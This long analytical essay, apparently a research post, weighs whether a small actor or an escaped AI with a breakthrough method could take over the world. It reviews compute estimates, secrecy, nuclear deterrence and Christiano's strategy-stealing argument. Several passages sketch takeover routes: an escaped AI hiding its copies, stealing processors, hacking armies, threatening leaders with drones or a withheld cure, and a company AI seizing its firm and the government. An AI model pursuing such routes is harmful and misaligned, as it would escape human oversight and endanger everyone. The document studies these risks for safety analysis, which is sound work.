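However, the companies may be working on the wrong method. Byrnes says that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. If the people who run AI companies agree, they will devote most of their processors and researchers to language models, and could leave an unfashionable idea for a small team to develop.

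### Is there room for a much more efficient AI?

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that sudden, very large gains in efficiency are unlikely. Engineers can often improve a new technology in every respect at once, but as it matures, they have to give up one advantage to get another. Cannell thinks the brain has nearly reached this stage.

Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, and uses about 10 watts. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. Cannell replies that a millionfold saving would leave too little energy for each operation to work reliably in an ordinary computer. "Reversible" computers might avoid this problem, but he expects them to be impractical for other reasons, such as their size or sensitivity to errors.

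Cannell's argument about software responds more directly to Byrnes. Over hundreds of millions of years, distantly related animals evolved brains that work in similar ways. AI researchers have since found the same general solution, neural networks, so Cannell sees little chance that a far better one remains undiscovered. He also draws on the history of video games, where programmers usually learned within a few years how to get the most from a new generation of hardware, and where even a very clever programmer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on a 20-year-old graphics card.

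Byrnes's argument requires only an AI that uses chips about as well as the brain uses its cells, because developers could then speed it up and copy it. He and Cannell therefore disagree mainly about whether researchers have already found the brain's method. One commenter on Byrnes's post agrees with Cannell, noting that several newer designs match the transformer without doing much better. But these designs all learn by predicting text, so they could share a limit that a different kind of learning would avoid.

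They also disagree about how much compute the brain's method needs. Cannell multiplies the brain's operations per second by about 32 years of learning, then adjusts for processors having much less memory than a brain and accessing it more slowly. He estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 calculations, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. The table shows how long each estimate would take on the hardware from earlier sections, if the work could be divided perfectly and training ran as fast as ordinary use.

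| Training needed | Eight H100s | 300 H100s | OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 (Byrnes) | 4 months | 3 days | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 (Cannell, low) | 16 years | 5 months | 2 hours |
| 10^26 (Cannell, high) | 1,600 years | 43 years | 10 days |

At Byrnes's figure, anyone with a server could do it. At Cannell's low figure, three people would need several million dollars, which is difficult but possible. A small actor might therefore still succeed if Byrnes were wrong by a factor of 50, though it would have money for only one or two attempts. At Cannell's high figure, only a large company or a state could do it.

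Cannell also used these numbers to estimate a limit on how fast an AI could improve after reaching human level. He assumed that each further level would take ten times as much compute, and that the world had fewer than a million high-end processors. If human-level training took 10^26 calculations, an AI that controlled all of those processors would need more than a week to advance one level. Cannell wrote when GPT-4 was among the largest models, and the supply of processors has grown a lot since then. Most of the new ones belong to large companies, so the limit has risen mainly for the larger side.

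### How often does technology jump?

History offers a rough check on claims about sudden breakthroughs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for cases where a technology moved far ahead of its previous trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump was 95 years. The investigation called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising.

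AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* began with about ninety suggestions and studied 38 trends in detail. These trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year, which would come to about 2.5% over the 25 years at the upper end of Byrnes's forecast.

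Even this may be too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, with big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and suspects that even that may be too many.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT for the same weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on a newly discovered physical effect, which would help Byrnes's case. But they also required a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the actor with the most resources built them first.

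Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Physicists had believed superconductivity was impossible at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and a related material passed 90 degrees the next year. By 1988, further discoveries raised the record to around 125 degrees. A surprising result in basic science had opened up a group of better materials, but its discoverers did not hold the record for long.

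Some of the other jumps brought little power. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. AI Impacts found that jumps were much more common in single features, such as size, than in measures of how well a product worked. An AI could likewise make a large jump on one test without becoming much better at gaining power.

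The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can look like a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they couldn't set the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly all the way across. When they did, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to follow a similar path, improving in obscurity until it suddenly passes language models. Grace notes, however, that people who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted a later jump, the intercontinental missile. A company that paid attention to small, unfashionable AI projects might get a similar warning.

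The study covers only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular, was a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition. The best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of the trend in chess.

But ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain equals less than four years of normal progress. So the discovery that Byrnes expects could transform the contest and still be too small for AI Impacts to count. The historical record suggests that jumps of a century or more are rare, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could suddenly get a few years ahead.

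### How long could the discovery stay secret?

If the small actor finds the method, it has an advantage until the larger side learns the method, trains its own version and runs it on far more hardware. On Byrnes's figures, the training would take weeks, so the length of the lead depends mostly on how soon the larger side learns how the method works.

Byrnes gives several reasons why the team might find it easier to keep its work secret than a language-model company would. It would need little money for processors, so it wouldn't have to find customers or impress investors. Its engineers would probably rather improve the system than sell it, and he doubts anyone outside the team would use it before it became superintelligent. A government would also find it almost impossible to track ten H100s.

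But he also thinks progress toward the method depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. If so, the larger side and the other small groups can read nearly everything that leads up to the discovery, and only the last few pieces could be secret.

A method that is simple enough for a small team to finish is also easy to steal or explain. Someone who leaves a team of three might take the whole discovery, while a company that loses a researcher still has its data centres and thousands of staff. On Hanson's list, a few crucial insights make a large lead more likely, but they also make each leak more damaging.

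Even without a leak, someone else might make the same discovery. How soon depends on whether the discovery comes from luck or from a build-up of shared knowledge. Suppose it is pure luck, nobody shares anything, and the whole field needs an average of 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range, to find it. After the first group succeeds, the others would need about another 15 years on average. If the larger side did a quarter of the field's research, it would need an average of 60 years to find the method alone. Under those conditions, a small actor could have a very long lead.

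If the discovery depends on published work, several groups are likely to be close at the same time, and the lead could be only months. A short lead seems more likely on Byrnes's own account, since he expects researchers to build on public experiments and a huge neuroscience literature. Other groups quickly imitated AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, which also suggests that leads are short. But everyone could see that those systems worked, and a team that kept its results to itself would give others no reason to start looking.

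The larger side could move quickly once it knew the basic idea. If 30 person-years of work remained and could be divided perfectly, 300 researchers could finish in about five weeks. In practice they would need longer because some steps have to follow others, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate. But even if the larger side took six months, it might overtake a team of three that still had years of work ahead. A leak would therefore hurt the small actor much more before it had finished than afterwards.

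Once both sides had the method, hardware would matter again. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. A team with a few hundred chips might run hundreds of them. A company with a large stock of chips could run hundreds of thousands of times as many as a person with one gaming computer. The company would also have its language models, staff and money.

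Byrnes answers that the first superintelligence would act before others overtook it. It could steal chips, use them to become more capable, and then steal more, or it could interfere with its competitors. Yudkowsky made the related point in 2008 that an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep others from using them, whereas any number of people can use the same idea. A lead of a few months might then be enough if there were enough poorly defended computers and unused opportunities (Byrnes's "free energy") for the AI to exploit.

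To take over the world, the small actor would also have to prevent anyone else from using the method, including groups it had never heard of. If tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence, defeating one company would not be enough. An actor that only wanted to do damage would have a much easier task, because it wouldn't need to find the method first or keep it secret.

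## How large a lead would defeat a state?

Suppose the small actor now has the best AI system in the world but doesn't yet have power over anyone. The system runs on rented or stolen processors and can act only through computers and people who do what it asks. To rule, the small actor must make governments obey and keep obeying, including those that would rather fight. The lead it needs depends on how much of this can be done with software alone and how much requires building physical things.

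### From capability to physical power

Software is the small actor's quickest means of attack. A far better AI could use existing equipment to break into computer networks, steal money, and deceive or pay people, and it could do enormous damage within days. But shutting down an army's communications would not give the attacker command of its soldiers, who would still have their weapons and officers. To take over, the small actor would need a force of its own, or a threat that worked on every government at once.

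Building a force of its own would take an AI much longer. It might design a good drone in an afternoon, but someone then has to build it, find out why it fails, make thousands more and transport them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Better AI could shorten these times, but construction also has to wait for permits, materials and specialised machines.

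Factories and data centres also need electricity. A small actor can easily buy enough for a few hundred processors, which use about as much as a few hundred homes. The largest future training clusters could need 100 gigawatts, according to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about the next decade of AI. Aschenbrenner thinks industrial capacity, above all power, will limit these clusters more than chip supply will.

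The small actor also needs people or robots. A state already has soldiers, police and officials, and most of them follow orders. A group of three would have to hire strangers, any of whom might report the group. Robots might be more loyal, but the small actor would first need factories to make them.

A small actor that starts with $1 million of machinery would have to double it about 20 times to reach $1 trillion, which is about what the United States spends on its armed forces each year. That would take 20 months at one doubling a month, or 20 years at one a year. Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, 20 doublings would take about 53 years, and the larger side would be growing too.

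A small actor could grow faster than an economy because it could buy, borrow or seize what others had already built. The calculation therefore applies only if the actor has to make everything itself. But others could notice each large purchase or theft.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops to dislodge a dug-in defender, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with about as many troops, tanks and guns as Iraq, or fewer. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

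Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's lopsided victory over Iraq in 1991 to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, all of which the Iraqis could understand. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's was in 1991.

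The comparison shows that a side can win easily without overwhelming numbers, but the coalition had more than better technology. It included some of the richest countries in the world, which had spent decades and huge sums turning their inventions into aircraft, tanks and trained crews. They also had the ships and bases to get all of this to the Gulf, and they bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A small actor with equally good designs would not be in the same position, because it would have none of the equipment.

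The coalition also sought only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein in power. When American-led forces overthrew him in 2003, they again defeated his army within weeks, but they then needed well over 100,000 troops in the country for years to fight an insurgency. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter either attack.

For four years after 1945, the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons and its largest economy, yet it did not take over the world. That lead was longer than the one Aschenbrenner considers decisive. The United States may have held back partly by choice, but it also had few bombs at first and needed time to make more.

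Aschenbrenner makes a bolder claim that is more favorable to a small actor. He thinks that if an intelligence explosion is fast enough, a lead of a few months could be decisive, because one side would have superhuman systems while the other still had roughly human-level ones. The leader might not need to deploy its AI widely. It could shut down opposing armed forces by hacking them, threaten every enemy leader with a fairly small swarm of drones, or release a biological weapon and withhold the cure.

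These attacks are the small actor's best chance because they need few factories. They are also the part of his argument with the least historical support. No one has disabled a major power's entire armed forces by hacking. Some leaders might obey a threat to kill them, but others could hide or hand command to people the attacker had not identified. An attacker who spreads a disease may kill millions without gaining control of the survivors.

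### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump in AI. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) restates the argument but withdraws an important part of it.

Kokotajlo starts from Christiano's expectation that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead should shrink to between about 4 months and 3 years. Technology companies often have leads of that length today.

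No country gained a decisive lead during the Industrial Revolution, which Kokotajlo attributed to leaked secrets. Spies had decades and a whole economy to steal from. A single AI company might have to keep its secrets for only a few years, or even months. He therefore thought that a company could start with a normal lead and hold it until it became decisive.

The same number of secret ideas gives a company a shorter lead in time when the whole field speeds up. Suppose the field produces 100 useful ideas a year and one company has 300 that nobody else knows. It is three years ahead. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, others can find 300 ideas in less than four months, so the company loses most of its lead in time even though it still has all its secrets. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

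The result depends on where progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind, much like the follower in the earlier calculation with equal compute. If the leader produces only 10% of its progress itself and gets the rest from public research, the analogy changes to one in which a strong wind also pushes both cars. The leader then gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that for such a project, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the 20th century.

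He still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. But an actor with a ten-thousandth of the larger side's resources would do a far smaller share, unless it had found a method that made most other research irrelevant.

Christiano granted more than Kokotajlo had expected, agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that he was not imagining a company at war with the United States. He pictured it gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", probably after its own AI had taken control of the company.

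In the discussion below the review, one reader suggested that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by ordinary military force, which would set an upper limit on the lead required. The reader saw no good way to find the lower limit, because small groups such as the conquistadors had sometimes conquered much larger societies with modest technological advantages. Half of world output is a huge amount for a small actor to control, and it might still not be enough against nuclear weapons.

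### When does a lead become wealth?

A small actor that can't win by software alone needs an economy, or control of one. Sytsma's report for the research organisation RAND models how an early lead in AI could turn into a lasting economic lead. The model has two rival economies, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do any work that people do. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (T), in how widely they deploy their AI (D), and in hardware (H). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so zero means they are equal.

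Apart from a temporary head start for the leader, the gaps change at these rates:

change in T = a·T + b·D

change in D = c·T − d·D − a penalty when D exceeds H

change in H = m·Y − e·H

Here Y is the income gap, and the other letters measure how strongly one gap affects another. The leader can learn only from AI it has the hardware to run, so D in the first line can't exceed H.

If a is negative, the follower gradually catches up by copying. If a is positive, a lead in technology grows on its own, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. The gaps can also widen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose copying closes the technology gap and the deployment gap by 20% a year each. If the leader has plenty of hardware, both gaps still widen when b times c is more than 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), because better AI and wider use each increase the other. When hardware is short, the leader can get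 a similar effect by spending its extra income on more hardware.

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The ranges in the table cover both cases.

| Length of head start | Runs in which the gaps close | Runs with a hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
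|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but barely affected how often the gaps closed. The outcome depended mostly on whether a lead tended to grow or fade after the head start ended. In the remaining runs, the economies diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

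Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. But we can't infer from this how likely such a gap is, because Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, an assumption that produces an explosion in about 62% of all runs. From his totals, roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without. The model is therefore useful for estimating what an explosion could do to two economies, but not for predicting whether one will happen.

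Even with an explosion, ten years is a long time for a small actor to survive. Sytsma's model also gives the leader more advantages than a small actor would have, because its leader is a whole economy with a head start in technology, deployment and hardware, whereas the small actor leads only in technology. When hardware is the bottleneck and investment adjusts quickly, the income gap in the model equals the technology gap plus the hardware gap (T + H). On a simple extension of that equation, a small actor with a ten-thousandth of its rival's hardware would need technology 10,000 times as good to earn the same income. To earn a hundred times as much as its rival, it would need technology a million times as good.

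Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. A strong combination of limits on chips, supplies and investment prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in about 12% of the runs with an explosion and 93% of those without one. One economy can take these measures against another, but a government has more direct options against three people inside its borders.

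The model does not include coercion, and Sytsma does not claim that the richer side could force the other to obey. He leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance. He also assumes that people keep control of their AI, so the model does not cover an AI that escapes. His results support the view that an early lead can grow for economic reasons, but they apply to a small actor only if it first acquires something like an economy.

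### Rivals that are only slightly behind

To defeat a state, a small actor might need an AI many capability levels ahead of the larger side's best system. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the common assumption that an AI at some level would beat anything weaker. (They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the best people at every kind of intellectual work.) If developers pass through a series of capability levels, a system at level 30 might defeat opponents who had only level 15, but not opponents at level 29.

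Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and doubt that AI advances will quickly lead to military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI, so even an excellent AI might not be able to speed up weapons production enough, at least at first.

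A large lead may also be hard to build. If each improvement takes more compute and data than the last, the leader needs more of both to advance than others need to catch up. Rivals can also catch up by distilling the leader's model or stealing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that even the major AI companies can't stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a small team would probably be easier to steal from once the state had found it.

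They acknowledge that an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms might still put one developer far ahead, but they leave open whether any actor could establish such a lead. Their doubts are about states and companies with huge resources, and apply more strongly to a small actor.

### Can AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons let a weaker state threaten unbearable damage to a stronger one. To conquer a nuclear state, an attacker must destroy or disable its weapons before the state can use them, intercept the ones it launches, or persuade its leaders to give in. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a small actor trying to take over the world would need to deal with all nine.

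Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make this possible. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice could sneak into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, or the AI might discover a way to switch the weapons off remotely. Most of these ideas require mass production, so switching the weapons off remotely would suit a small actor best. But he offers it only as an example of what a completely new technology might do.

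The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. According to the editors' summary, he argues that AI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against its missiles. A first strike would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or deliver its bombs by other means. He concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

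A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a state has 200 hidden missiles and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average two missiles survive, and if the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 200 only about 13% of the time. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, its chance of missing each missile must be no more than about 1 in 3,900. The same problem applies to missile defence. Aschenbrenner gives the example of an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. If they had carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through.

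The chances might not be independent, however. One flaw in a command system could disable every missile, and one good decoy could fool every sensor. An AI that found the flaw would not need to track down the missiles one by one. But it would have to be sure that the flaw was real and that the defender had no backup, and it could not confirm either without attacking.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review this dispute in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* without settling it. They report the fear that AI could locate submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, and Fearon's reply that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. They add that AI might make some nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack. Fearon also doubts that we can usefully define superintelligence. They object that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable,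 and suggest that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas asking how humans could defeat them.

This is a reasonable warning against certainty, but it doesn't show that every goal is achievable. The warning also matters much more for an AI far beyond human ability than for one slightly better than the larger side's. The nuclear objection is therefore strong if the lead is modest, but weaker if it is enormous.

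Deterrence can also fail without a successful disarming strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that fast autonomous weapons could attack nuclear command systems, that better intelligence could make governments fear that their weapons are vulnerable, and that AI in military decision-making could leave leaders too little time to avoid a mistake. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly think a rival is about to neutralise their weapons, they might attack first. In this way, a small actor could help cause a nuclear war it had no hope of winning.

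A small actor might also be hard to deter. A state can't easily threaten a team that it can't find, or an escaped AI with copies in many countries, and it would be reluctant to use nuclear weapons on its own territory. But to rule openly, the small actor would need data centres, factories and land, and a nuclear state could threaten all of them. So nuclear weapons might not stop the small actor from attacking, but they would make its gains much harder to hold.

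Fearon expects AI to make its biggest difference in the ability to do damage. He worries that it could help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or spread propaganda that breaks down social cohesion.

### How long would the lead have to last?

The table compares what each argument requires. All the arguments are mainly about states or large companies, which already have much of the industry that a small actor lacks.

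| Argument | Lead required |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, if hacking or a few new weapons are enough | Months, during a fast intelligence explosion |
| Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison | One to three years, plus the industry to build the weapons |
| Kokotajlo on soft takeoff | About four months to three years, though he later found such leads hard to keep |
| Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion | About ten years of growth to become a hundred times richer |
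| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Possibly many capability levels, enough to weaken nuclear deterrence |
| Fearon | No safe lead against a well-prepared nuclear state |

A small actor that discovered a new kind of AI could plausibly hold a lead of a few months. But even at the low end of Sytsma's range, a data centre takes 15 months to build, so an actor with a six-month lead would have to win with software, existing machines and whatever weapons it could make in small numbers.

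To hold a lead of several years, the smaller actor would have to keep its method secret for that long, which is hard to do while using the lead. A team can improve its AI in secret, but it can't easily build robot factories, buy hundreds of thousands of processors or threaten governments without revealing its lead. Once it does these things openly, the larger side knows a better method exists and has a strong reason to look for it.

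An escaped AI would have the same problem. It might hide better than people and use companies that didn't know who they were working for. It could then gather some money and equipment before anyone noticed, though enough of either for an army would be hard to hide. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months can be enough, the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to attack all its opponents at once. Otherwise, it would have to spend years building strength while states with far more weapons, people and processors tried to stop it.

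## Would better-resourced defenders stop it?

A small actor with the best AI would still face opponents with far more money, hardware and people. If their AI were nearly as good, they could do most of what the small actor did, but on a larger scale, and would probably keep it from taking over the world, though preventing every attack would be much harder. If the small actor's AI were far better, their resources might not help much.

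### The case for the larger side

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, has argued that defenders would have more AI than a lone attacker. If one ill-intentioned person could build a dangerous system, he says, large and well-funded groups could build systems that specialise in defeating it. He compares these systems to a police force.

A specialist system would only have to find and disable one opponent, so it would not have to be smarter than that opponent in every way. Its owners could also work openly, by asking a cloud company to switch off a customer's servers, asking a bank to freeze an account, or warning every other developer. The small actor would have to rely on theft, deceit or people who didn't know who they were working for.

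Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a broader version of this argument, about a contest between people and an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one. For example, if the AI makes money by trading shares, the group's own AI can trade shares too and give the group the profits. "Stealing" is a game theory term for using a strategy that an opponent could have used.

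Christiano supposes that the hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and able to use the same strategies. If the total amount of influence is fixed, the AI and each of the groups can expect a hundredth of it, so people can expect to keep 99%. In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that the groups could do even better by working together to shut the AI down.

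An expected share of 1% is an average, so if the winner takes everything, it means a 1% chance of ruling the world. An actor with a ten-thousandth of the world's resources would have a 0.01% chance, but if a thousand such actors tried, the chance that one of them succeeded would be about 10%. The argument also doesn't rule out a takeover by one of the 99 groups, even if every small actor fails.

Shah thought that people with 99% of the resources would probably keep them, as long as their AI did what they wanted and they didn't fight one another. He was less sure how that situation would arise, because he worried more about everyone deploying AI that nobody could control. But he accepted that it might arise if most AI was safe and a malicious actor deliberately built a dangerous system. This is similar to the small actor's situation, so Christiano's argument may fit this question better than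 the one he wrote it for.

Christiano considered the assumption a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. Many of his readers were more doubtful. On the post's page, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. The median was 28%, and only four people gave more than 50%. Byrnes gave 20% and Kokotajlo 21%. These readers chose to answer, so they may not represent AI researchers.

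### Where copying fails

Christiano thinks the most important exception is that people might be able to build very capable AI without being able to make it pursue their goals. An escaped AI can let its own copies make every decision, but opponents who don't trust their AI systems can't safely give them the same control. Some leading companies paused training in 2026 for safety reasons, and a reckless rival would not have had to pause.

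Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the post with Christiano at length, argued that even a trustworthy AI might not be enough. He imagined playing chess against a superhuman program. He could see its position improving but couldn't stop it unless he let a program of his own choose all his moves. In the same way, people who insist on understanding and approving each step would lose to an AI that acts without waiting for human approval.

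Christiano replied that the defenders' AI could search for good strategies the same way its opponent did, without having to watch the opponent and imitate it. It could also gather money, technology and other resources that would be useful whatever its owners later wanted. This answers Dai's worry about strategies the defenders can't observe, but it requires them to give their AI a lot of freedom, which a government may be slow to do.

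Large organisations can be slow even when they trust their tools. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, describe this problem from inside Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They also write that the American defence establishment has little ability to use the most powerful AI models for many of its needs, partly because it lacks computing infrastructure and buys things too slowly. A state with 10,000 times the resources of a small actor may therefore be able to use only a fraction of them in the first few weeks.

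*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) rejects LeCun's conclusion for similar reasons. Byrnes expects well-behaved AI systems to fail as defenders in many scenarios because people won't trust them enough, they will lack resources, and attacking may be easier than defending. For instance, an AI that hunts for a hostile program might need to enter millions of private computers without their owners' permission. The hostile program would do so anyway, but a company that tried it would break the law in most countries.

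The small actor may also accept harms that its opponents won't. Christiano notes that people need to stay alive to benefit from winning, while an AI might not need them to. Such an AI could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. A team of three people would be as vulnerable to a plague as everyone else. Christiano adds that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. An escaped AI that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose its electricity unless it had robots to replace them.

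Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that the 99-to-1 argument also treats influence as a fixed total. An actor can destroy things and use the threat of destruction to bargain. Suppose the defenders have 99 units of wealth, and an actor with one unit threatens to destroy half of everything unless they give it ten. If the defenders are certain that it would carry out the threat, and that it would leave them alone once paid, paying leaves them with 89 units instead of about 50. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the threat is real, they expect to lose about five units by refusing, so they should refuse. Even a successful threat would leave the actor with only 11% of the total, and other groups would have a reason to try the same thing.

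Dai also mentioned people who want everyone dead, for example because they want to end all suffering. They have no use for the influence that the defenders are trying to keep, and they can use strategies that nobody else would want to copy. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage. This advantage doesn't help anyone who wants to rule, but a world that can survive many attempts to take it over might still not survive a group that wants everyone dead.

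The capability gap weakens the argument most directly, because Christiano's division into equal groups works only if each group can use its resources as well as the small actor can. Suppose the small actor has a ten-thousandth of the larger side's hardware, as in earlier examples. If its software is 10,000 times as efficient, it has half of the combined AI labour, and if its software is a million times as efficient, it has 99%. In the second case, the small actor would be the majority, at least in AI labour, and could copy anything the larger side's AI did. The larger side would still have its armies, factories and officials, which this comparison leaves out.

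### Unused opportunities

How much a far better AI could do with its advantage depends partly on which opportunities others have left open. *Foom & Doom 1* calls unused opportunities to gain power "free energy", a term Byrnes credits to Yudkowsky by way of Christiano. They include profitable investments that nobody has made, processors that nobody has hacked, secured or rented at a high price, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation.

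How much free energy is available depends on an actor's abilities and on what it is willing to do. A superintelligence might find a great deal in a world where a clever person would find none left. A chance to extort money with a biological weapon counts as free energy only for an actor willing to take it.

Christiano argues that earlier AI systems would use up these opportunities. By the time a very capable hostile AI appeared, slightly weaker systems would have made the profitable trades, repaired the insecure software and bid up the price of processors, leaving little for a newcomer with only a slight advantage to gain.

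Byrnes thinks the change would be too fast for better-resourced defenders to prevent a takeover. If a new kind of AI went from useless to superintelligent within two years, a huge number of opportunities would appear very quickly. He thinks five years of widespread but mediocre human-level AI would not use them up, because the superintelligence that came later could still outbid or overpower the mediocre systems. He expects the same result if progress takes three or five steps instead of one, because at least one step would create enough new opportunities for the newest system to overpower everything before it.

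Which of them is right depends on the size of the steps. If AI becomes a million times more capable in five steps, at least one step must be an improvement of about sixteenfold or more. If it takes 60 equal steps, each improves on the last by only 26%. A small actor that made one of the 60 steps would find that others had already taken almost everything it could take, while one that made the whole jump in secret would not face this problem. Christiano's reply is therefore strong when someone improves an ordinary language model in a garage, but much weaker when the advance is the sudden discovery that Byrnes expects.

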